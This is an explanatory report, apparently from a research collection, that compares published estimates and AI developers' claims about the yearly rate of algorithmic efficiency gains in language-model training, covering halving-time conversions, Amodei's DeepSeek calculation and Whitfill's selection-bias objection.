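# Public Estimates and AI Developers' Claims About the Speed of Algorithmic Progress

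## What a rate of algorithmic progress measures

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given capability. The best-known figures for its speed do not obviously agree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, guessed that the gain was "~4x/year". In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

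Regulators and forecasters both rely on such figures. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation will miss more and more dangerous models as the computation needed to train them falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that the threshold would have to fall too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about the model's outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

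### Training compute and the scaling curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. A language model is a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts while the model works through text in short units called tokens. Ho and colleagues use a standard approximation for the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

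Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a scaling curve plots capability against training compute. In Amodei's example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so that a given score takes less compute. The size of that shift is called the compute multiplier. In Amodei's example, a 2x multiplier would reduce the cost of a 40% score from $10 million to $5 million.

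Suppose a developer's old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 5 × 10²³. The new method's compute multiplier is 2. If the developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method, it gets the model that the old method would have produced with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's effective compute is therefore 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. If the developer finds a further 1.5x multiplier a year later and also triples its training compute, effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁴ × 2 × 1.5, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

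That sum assumes that improvements multiply cleanly. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, warn that they may combine in ways that are hard to predict. Their own estimate of effective compute, which they call speculative, multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain, for a 7.5-million-fold increase. Most of that growth came from bigger runs. Newer figures for effective compute are also easy to mistake for rates of algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about 10x a year, but this includes better hardware and larger investment as well as better algorithms.

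One can also measure the curve's shift vertically, as a gain in capability for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways and gives the vertical shift in capability points per year. Only the horizontal shift gives an efficiency rate, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year.

A single rate also applies only if the curve keeps its slope as it moves. Some changes of method, called scale-dependent improvements, improve efficiency more at large scale than at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a new design beats an old one by some factor at 2018 model sizes and by ten times that factor at 2025 sizes. Developers who adopted the design in 2018 and then only built bigger models would show a tenfold efficiency gain over those seven years,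 even though nobody had improved the method in that time.

### Yearly factors and halving times

Some authors quote a yearly factor and others a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed capability halves. If the need falls by a factor r each year, then after t months it stands at r^(−t/12) of its starting level. Setting this equal to one half gives

halving time in months = 12 / log₂(r)

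| Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Fall over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | 16 | 2.8x |
| 3x | 7.6 | 9x |
| 4x | 6.0 | 16x |
| 6x | 4.6 | 36x |
| 10x | 3.6 | 100x |
| 60x | 2.0 | 3,600x |

The top row matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, a halving every 16 months. The bottom row is the higher of two headline figures in Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months converts to 2.8x a year, which most later authors round to 3x. Their 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months converts to 5.3x to 1.8x a year.

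When progress is fast, small differences in halving time correspond to large differences in the rate of progress. Over two years, a halving time of 3.6 months produces a hundredfold fall, while one of 2.0 months produces a 3,600-fold fall.

Conversion can also make figures look more alike than they are. Byrnes argues that three figures with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months describe different things, though he notes that they look like independent confirmation of one another. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

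### Four quantities that go by the name of efficiency

People use "efficiency" to refer to the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability, the compute needed to run a finished model, the price of a token, or the cost of a completed task. Hardware costs, profit margins and competition affect token prices and task costs, but not the two compute measures, which count operations.

Hernandez and Brown chose to count training FLOP for this reason. They found that the FLOP needed to reach one image-recognition target fell tenfold over four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The dollar figure combines better algorithms with faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity. Hernandez and Brown's FLOP count covers only the final training run, not the rest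 of the development work. The line between software and hardware is also not perfectly sharp. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate a halving time of about 9 months for image recognition, and think their method picks up better code libraries for graphics chips, which Hernandez and Brown's may miss.

Hardware price performance is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz et al., 2023) attributes its rise mainly to denser and more specialised chips, and partly to better power supply and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a rate of about 1.3x a year, which is slower than algorithmic progress but enough to confuse comparisons. If the FLOP needed for a fixed capability fall 3x in a year while each dollar buys 1.3 times as many, the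 dollar cost of training falls 3.9x, so "3x" and "4x" can both correctly describe the same year. Speakers don't always make clear which unit they mean, and Amodei counts new generations of hardware among the things that shift the curve.

Inference compute, the computation needed to run a model, may not fall at the same rate as training compute. In image recognition the two fell at roughly similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that inference compute at one level of accuracy fell 18-fold over five years, halving every 15 months, though they had few data points. Developers of language models have more room to trade one for the other. By the formula above, a model with half the parameters and twice the training tokens takes the same compute to train, but about half as much to produce each token. If the two models are equally capable, inference compute has halved with no change in training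 efficiency. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. Byrnes believes that distillation explains most of the fall in inference compute at constant quality. The distinction between training and inference also matters for Tadepalli's model, which concerns the compute that runs automated researchers but takes its efficiency rates from a literature that includes Ho and colleagues' training estimate.

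A provider can cut its price per token because the model has become cheaper to run, because chips have become cheaper, or because a competitor has forced its margin down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the first cause. It uses only open-weight models, which leave little room for monopoly pricing because any firm may host them, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline is about 3x a year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but it is inferred from prices and describes the cost of running models.

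Cost per task is the price of a token times the number of tokens a task uses. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) computes it from posted prices and the output tokens each model uses on a fixed set of tests. Cost per task and price per token can move in opposite directions. If a new model costs a quarter as much per token but reasons at eight times the length, the customer's bill doubles. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, may have no stable cost per task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that token use on coding tasks varied widely between problems and between runs, and that using more tokens did not bring more success.

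### Catching up and moving the frontier

Suppose the first model to reach some score is trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later another model matches it with 10²⁴. That tenfold fall in training compute is catch-up progress. Scher points out that an outsider can measure it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

Progress at the frontier is the gain in the best available capability that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires knowing what old methods could have done with today's resources. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up 2012 models with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they match 2018 models. Nobody carried out such runs, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

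Catching up should go faster because a follower knows that the goal is attainable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A newsletter of Epoch AI, the research institute where Ho works, gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting counts this as a thirtyfold gain because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. But if a developer's largest run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling that model would let it reach the same capability with less compute, but not a higher capability.

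Hernandez and Brown suggest that catch-up figures may understate progress because the record for a capability begins only when some system first has it, and the largest saving may already have happened by then. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. No catch-up measurement would include that factor. A catch-up rate is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on progress at the frontier, and a claim about either does not refute a claim about the other.

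### Better methods and better data

The usual definition of algorithmic progress counts reductions in the compute needed for a given score, whether they come from new designs and training procedures or from cleaner or better-chosen training text. Epoch AI's newsletter calls the name a misnomer because it suggests only the former, and prefers "software progress". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead lists data as a separate input, alongside compute and algorithms.

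How much of the gain from better data a study captures depends on how it measures performance. Ho and colleagues scored models on how well they predict held-out text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark results and practical use much more than text prediction. Ho and colleagues also studied only pre-training, the initial, general training on large amounts of text. They left out post-training, which uses methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to shape a model for particular tasks and for reasoning. Some advances cannot be expressed as an efficiency rate, and Byrnes's examples include the ability to handle images as well as text.

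### Insiders and public estimates

An insider here means a frontier AI developer or one of its leaders or staff. An insider claim is a number that an insider gives without the data behind it. A public estimate is a published figure whose data and method outsiders can inspect. Ho and colleagues, for instance, put their code and dataset online.

This report classifies a figure by the evidence given for it, not by who employs its author. Hernandez and Brown worked at OpenAI, but they described their method and calculations, so theirs is a public estimate. Amodei cites a 2020 paper by his team for a rate of about 1.68x a year, which is also a public estimate. A few lines later he guesses that the rate is now 4x without showing a calculation, so that figure is a developer's claim.

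Insiders also do not always give the higher number. *The Closing Window* quotes public estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by 3x to 60x a year, and Amodei's guess is near the bottom of that range.

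## What developers have said about training efficiency

Frontier developers hold most of the records that would show how fast their training methods improve, and several have given figures for the improvement. Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, each give a yearly rate. OpenAI, xAI and Meta have each compared a new model with an older one, but the developers usually don't say how long the gain took, which is needed to calculate a yearly rate.

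### Amodei's guess of 4x a year

Amodei published his essay on 29 January 2025, about a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price. Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%, and many people concluded that powerful AI was far cheaper to build than they had thought. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's costs were about what the field should have expected. His argument depended on an estimate of the normal rate of improvement.

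He describes progress as a series of separate discoveries, writing that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, "frequently small ones (~1.2x), sometimes medium-sized ones (~2x)", and once in a while one of about 10x. He does not say exactly how often each size occurs, so the sizes alone do not imply a rate. If the gains multiply cleanly, a 4x year takes seven or eight of the small discoveries or two of the medium ones. A single 10x discovery would equal 20 months of progress at that pace, so a rate measured over a year or two depends heavily on whether a large discovery occurs in that period.

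Amodei discusses the rate in only a few sentences. He starts from the 1.68x a year reported in OpenAI's 2020 study of image recognition. He thinks progress has "probably sped up significantly since" and adds that the older figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". He writes, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year."

It is unclear whether the 4x includes better chips. It does if it corrects the older figure for everything that figure left out, in which case it is the yearly fall in the cost of training. But the remark about hardware may be an aside, and the 4x may refer to algorithms alone. The broader reading fits the essay better, because Amodei counts hardware, and more efficient use of it, among the things that shift the curve, and he later applies the 4x to dollar costs.

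If the 4x does include hardware, the part due to algorithms is smaller. Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in computer chips, amounted to perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per decade, according to Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). That is 1.26x to 1.41x a year, which brackets the 1.3x a year quoted earlier for the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Taking 1.35x as a middle value:

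4 / 1.35 ≈ 3.0

The ends of the range give 2.8x and 3.2x. The remainder would be even smaller if developers were also using each chip more fully, which saves time and money without reducing the number of operations. A 10% yearly gain in chip utilization would lower 3.0x to 2.7x.

Right after his guess, Amodei links to "another estimate" without naming it. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, an essay on a personal website, identifies it as Epoch AI's March 2024 report, which presents Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months, or 2.8x a year. Neither of the publications Amodei cites gives a figure of 4x. The difference comes from his own judgement and perhaps from hardware, and without hardware his figure is almost the same as theirs. Even the full 4x is within Ho and colleagues' confidence interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. Their data end in 2023, so their estimate could not reflect any later acceleration.

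### The DeepSeek calculation

Amodei applies the rate to DeepSeek-V3, the pre-trained model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million. He compares it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" to train, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The argument has three steps:

1. At 4x a year, a model as good as these should by early 2025 cost 3 to 4 times less to train.
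2. DeepSeek-V3 is not as good. Amodei puts it about 2x behind on the scaling curve, meaning that even with the old methods a model of its quality would have cost half as much.
3. Multiplying the two, 4 × 2 = 8, so a training cost about 8 times lower would be "totally normal".

For a $6 million model to represent an eightfold saving, the model it is compared with must have cost $48 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may well have cost less than that, which is presumably why Amodei calls DeepSeek "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

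His own dates suggest a smaller on-trend saving. He says Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He also describes V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older". At 4x a year, 7 to 10 months of progress comes to 2.2x to 3.2x, which puts the on-trend saving between 4.5x and 6.3x. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, the actual saving was 5x, which is on trend rather than below it.

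None of this is evidence for the 4x rate, because the calculation assumes it. Amodei introduces the rate with an "if", but he now calls it a "historical trend", whereas a few paragraphs earlier it was a guess about "today". The table reverses the calculation to find the rate that the DeepSeek case implies, using a $6 million model trained 7 to 10 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yearly factor if the models are equally good | If DeepSeek-V3 is 2x behind | If DeepSeek-V3 is 4x behind |
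|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4.2x–7.9x | 1.8x–2.4x | below 1x |
| $30 million | 6.9x–15.8x | 3.0x–4.8x | 1.3x–1.5x |
| $40 million | 9.7x–25.9x | 4.2x–7.9x | 1.8x–2.4x |

The middle cell agrees with 4x, but the cells around it range from almost no progress to 26x. The result depends most on the quality gap, and Amodei gives only an impression of its size. He calls 2x "quite generous" to DeepSeek, so he thinks the true gap is larger, and a larger gap implies slower progress.

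Amodei notes that outsiders can check the size of DeepSeek's model but not the number of training tokens, so they cannot fully confirm the $6 million figure. That figure covers one training run and excludes the research behind it. Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek distilled Western models. If it did, part of the saving came from using models that others had already built.

Other insiders seem to have shared his view of DeepSeek. Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported in his *Obsolete Newsletter* that a researcher at a leading US AI company said the results were "within the improvement range that we'd expect from standard algorithmic improvement". Another found nothing unexpected in them. This suggests that people inside these companies were used to severalfold savings each year. Neither researcher gave a number, so their comments don't help to decide between 3x and 5x.

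### Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's estimate dates from the year before. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he then launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In its opening chapter, he estimates that training compute and "algorithmic efficiencies" each grow by "~0.5 orders of magnitude" a year. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2, which corresponds to a halving time of 7.2 months.

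Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases the figure on public estimates from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition and Epoch AI's work on language models. He writes that progress at the frontier is harder to measure because the leading laboratories do not publish internal data. His figure therefore does not confirm the public estimates from inside a laboratory, and he and Ho and colleagues are largely a single source for "about 3x".

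Aschenbrenner also rounds up slightly. The two studies' halving times convert to 2.5x and 2.8x a year, and he uses 3.2x. Over four years, the studies' rates compound to gains of 40x and 64x, while his compounds to the 100x in his forecast for the four years after GPT-4. His forecast has a wide range, from 10x to 1,000x, or 1.8x to 5.6x a year.

From public information, he infers a total efficiency gain of 10x to 100x over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or 1.8x to 3.2x a year. His headline rate is therefore at the top of his own range for those models. His evidence includes the Chinchilla result, a rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, which he credits with a gain of 3x or more. He also cites API prices and Google's claim that Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra with "significantly less" compute. Google's wording suggests an efficiency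 gain but is too vague to give a rate.

Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, covers only improvements to the base model, which is the model after pre-training. He counts gains from later training, step-by-step reasoning and tool use separately, as "unhobbling", and considers them roughly as large. His view of total progress is therefore well above 3.2x a year, though he does not give a total figure.

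### New models compared with old ones

OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x" in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanied its release on 27 February 2025. OpenAI did not say what period the gain covered, how it was measured or what "computational efficiency" meant. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, just under two years earlier, and a tenfold gain over that time is about 3.2x a year. But release dates are a loose guide to when the work happened. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, infers from the model's 2023 training-data cut-off that OpenAI probably finished training it long before the release.

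"Computational efficiency" is also ambiguous. It may mean that reaching GPT-4's level now took a tenth of the training compute, which would make it a measure of algorithmic progress. It probably does not mean that GPT-4.5 was cheaper to run, because OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens at launch, against $30 for the standard version of GPT-4. But if the phrase refers to training, GPT-4.5's modest gains are harder to explain. Interconnects estimates that the model took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, with five times the parameters and twice the data. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the same tenfold figure and found the improvements limited for such an increase. If efficiency also rose tenfold, GPT-4.5 had 100 times GPT-4's effective compute. Whoever wrote the sentence may have confused a larger training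 run with a more efficient one. The same sentence called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model", a description that OpenAI dropped from an updated version of the card.

xAI's claim concerns a different stage of training. When it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the company credited infrastructure and algorithmic work that "increased the compute efficiency of our training by 6x". The passage in xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) is about reinforcement learning, and it names neither a starting date nor the result that xAI held constant. Six times over a year would be 6x a year, and six times over half a year would be 36x, so the statement does not fix a rate at all.

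A saving in one stage of training also produces a smaller saving overall. xAI described its reinforcement learning as running "at pretraining scale". If pre-training and reinforcement learning would each otherwise take half of the total compute, cutting one of them sixfold leaves 1/2 + 1/12, or 58%, of the original total, a gain of 1.7x. Large savings were probably easier to find in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Six months earlier, Amodei had described this sort of reinforcement learning as new and very early on its scaling curve.

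Meta's claim is the largest and has the clearest basis. On 8 April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, after spending nine months rebuilding its pre-training methods. To test the new methods, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the training FLOP needed to reach a specific level of performance. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports reaching the same capabilities "with over an order of magnitude less compute" than Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. This is algorithmic progress as defined in this report, measured in training FLOP and including gains from better data.

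Llama 4 Maverick had come out in April 2025, a year before the newer model, so Meta's figure works out to more than 10x a year. If the whole gain came during the nine-month rebuild, the annual rate would be more than 21x. Both rates are several times Amodei's guess.

Meta started from behind, so its gain may overstate how fast the field as a whole moved. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) notes that the Llama models had a "middling reception" from users and in independent rankings. If the best methods anywhere were 3.3 times as efficient as Meta's in April 2025 and improved 3x over the following year, Meta could have gained 10x just by drawing level. A comparison with its strongest rivals would show how much of the gain came from catching up. Meta says its model is "significantly more efficient than the leading base models available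 for comparison", but gives no number in the text. The comparison probably left out the strongest closed models, since their developers do not normally release base models.

Meta projected the new recipe's performance from small models, so the saving could be larger or smaller at full size if some of the improvements depend on scale. Meta did not specify the performance level or the measure behind the figure in its announcement. The claim also excludes post-training, which is easy to miss in secondhand accounts. Fortune (2026), for example, described the rebuild as covering Meta's whole "AI stack".

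| Claim | Date | Stated gain | Stated basis | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | ~0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Public studies | 3.2x |
| Amodei | January 2025 | ~4x a year | A guess | 4x, or about 3x without hardware |
| OpenAI | February 2025 | More than 10x | None | About 3.2x or more, from release dates |
| xAI | July 2025 | 6x | None | Unknown |
| Meta | April 2026 | More than 10x | Scaling law fitted to small models | More than 10x, or more than 21x over nine months |

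According to Epoch AI's summary of the public evidence, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, "possibly even ten times or more". Epoch also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's claims, which apply to the field as a whole, are at the low end of that range. Meta's claim is at or above the high end, but it describes one company's improvement over its own previous model.

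### Larger numbers for other quantities

Developers have also given much larger figures that are not efficiency rates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses an estimate that effective training compute grew about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, and the figure also includes an allowance of 3x a year for post-training. The website Teslamagz quotes Elon Musk, who heads xAI, as saying that the field is "off by two orders of magnitude in terms of intelligence density per gigabyte". This is a guess about how much more capable a model of a given file size could become, and it has no date.

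The figure most likely to mislead is a 52x speed-up in training code, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) presents as evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. In a test repeated for each new model, Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

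The test measures running time, not the number of operations. Suppose the original code keeps the chip busy only 1% of the time. A rewrite that performs the same operations but keeps the chip busy 52% of the time would run 52 times faster without reducing the training FLOP. A developer whose code already kept its chips busy 40% of the time could gain at most a factor of 2.5 this way. Anthropic notes in a footnote that a large multiple may partly reflect slow starting code, and it warns readers not to take the multiple for a speed-up of real training runs.

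The rise from 3x to 52x shows that models have become better at optimising programs. It is not a yearly rate either, because every model starts with the same kind of unoptimised code and the later result does not build on the earlier one. Similarly, the human benchmark does not imply that one researcher can make frontier training four times cheaper in an afternoon.

Better tools may well speed up algorithmic progress, but how much is a separate question. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. This 4x describes how much work people get done and is unrelated to Amodei's 4x. Converting it into an efficiency rate would require knowing how many more compute multipliers people find through the extra work. Anthropic gives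 no figure for that, and it reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

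## Estimates from the records of released models

Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's list of compute multipliers, but they can study the models it releases. To estimate how fast efficiency is improving, a researcher needs each model's release date, capability and training compute. Release dates are public. Capability is harder to track over many years because models soon approach full marks on most tests. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute because many developers don't disclose it.

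Anson Ho, lead author on the 8-month estimate, reviewed this work for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He sorted the methods into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

### Two ways to read the record

A researcher picks a capability level, such as a score of 50 on some test, and finds the first model to reach it. The researcher then goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the level with less compute than any model before it. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these record lows gives the yearly fall in compute. Suppose the first model, released in January 2024, takes 10²⁵ FLOP, another released in July takes 4 × 10²⁴, and a third released the following January takes 10²⁴. The line falls by a factor of ten a year. The researcher would leave out a model released in October 2024 that takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the July model used less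 compute.

The statistical method uses all the models at once. The researcher writes an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date, and adjusts its constants until the predictions match the data as closely as possible. One constant measures how much performance improves each year at the same compute. Another measures how much it improves with extra compute, which lets the researcher convert the yearly improvement into a reduction in the compute needed for the same performance.

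*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that fitting an equation is appealing because it in effect averages over many capability levels, while a line on a graph depends on the level the researcher picks. But the fit needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The 8-month halving time

Ho and colleagues took the statistical route. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

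L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect model could not avoid. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow.

To bring in time, they assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. In a model trained t years after some reference date, N parameters do the work of N × e^(gt), and D tokens do the work of D × e^(ht). Fitting the equation to real models gives g and h. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the efficiency rate is e^(g + h) a year. The halving times combine in a similar way:

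1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)

For example, if the parameters needed to reach a given loss halved every 24 months and the data needed halved every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They could use the 231 for which they knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in loss among the models left out. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year.

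The equation assumes steady exponential progress, but the data provide little evidence about whether progress was steady. Amodei believes progress has sped up significantly since 2020. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by splitting their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, though they warned that the test could easily miss a modest one.

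They were also cautious about compounding the rate over long periods. From 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a compute saving of about 22,000x, but they saw no saving even half that large in their data. Nobody in 2014 had trained a language model with enough compute for such a comparison. Some improvements also depend on scale, so a small model built with every modern technique might not match a much larger old one.

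### How the interval widened

The 8-month figure has stayed the same since 2024, but the uncertainty around it has grown. In the first version of the paper, the 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the 90% confidence interval was 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval for the same estimate, so the uncertainty grew by more than the two ranges suggest.

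In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x a year and attributes the widening to updated data. These rates correspond to halving times of 22 months and 2 months, so this appears to be the NeurIPS interval in other units, with one of the two confidence levels misstated. Epoch AI also mentions a bug in the paper's code that changed the numbers very little.

Nearly all the extra uncertainty is on the fast side. The original interval was 1.8x to 5.3x a year, so the lower end has barely moved while the upper end has risen twelvefold. The first version already showed signs of this. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing equations, the central halving time was 7.8 months, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or from 256x down to 1.6x a year. Most later authors quoted the narrow interval, which depends on the preferred equation being the right one.

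### Whitfill's objection

The equation also gives every laboratory the same efficiency on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better methods than xAI in the same year.

Laboratories decide how far to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so differences in the quality of their methods can bias the estimates rather than just add noise. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to the extra data, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If a laboratory with better methods can instead lead the market with a modest amount of data and sees no reason to use more, the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill says it is hard to know which pattern is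 more common.

He used a simulation to see how large the error could be, taking the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and inventing the differences between laboratories. The true simulated growth rate was 45% a year, but the fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these numbers depend heavily on how much he let the laboratories differ.

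Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect that the published rate is too high. The exponent β in the scaling law describes how quickly the loss falls as data grows. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

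The factor of nine applies to the growth rate in the exponent, so it lengthens the halving time ninefold, from 8 months to 6 years. The yearly gain falls from 2.8x to about 1.12x. Dividing 2.8 by nine would be a mistake, because the result, 0.31x, would mean that methods were getting worse. Even 1.12x assumes that all the progress came from better use of data, but some of it came from better use of parameters.

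Whitfill notes that the original paper attributes its low β to the scale of the models in its dataset. The difference may also come from the equations. The equation used in the experiments that produced 0.37 included E, the unavoidable loss. Ho and colleagues mostly set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and they report that this did not change the halving time in practice.

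Suppose, for example, that a model's loss is 2.2, of which 1.8 is unavoidable, and the other 0.4 falls with data at the experimental exponent of 0.37. Doubling the data cuts the 0.4 to 0.31, so the total falls from 2.2 to 2.11. A researcher who assumes that none of the loss is unavoidable will see a fall of only 4% and infer an exponent of about 0.06. But a year of better methods equivalent to doubling the data would also cut the loss by 4%, so the researcher would still correctly conclude that the year's progress was worth a doubling. An estimate of β can therefore be too low even when the estimated rate of progress is right, which makes the ninefold gap weak evidence of bias. The general objection still stands, because the data don't rule out a link between a laboratory's methods and its scale.

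Ho accepts the objection in Epoch AI's newsletter, calling his own assumption "clearly false" and the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He replies that several different methods all suggest severalfold savings each year, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. The strength of that reply depends on the other methods, some of which avoid part of the problem.

### Slopes from a single family of models

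Developers often release a family of models that differ in size but were built with the same methods and data. Only compute varies much within a family, so when models are compared within one, differences between laboratories cannot distort the measured effect of compute. Two papers from late 2025 use such comparisons.

Ho and four co-authors wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five, but the code is public, so the result counts as a public estimate. The paper first places 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Its equation predicts a model's score on a test from the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

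They then assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k says how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate takes two steps:

1. Measure k within each of three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1) and take the average, which is 0.168.
2. Use that k to work out b for every model, and see how fast b rises among the most capable models of their time. It rises by 0.297 a year.

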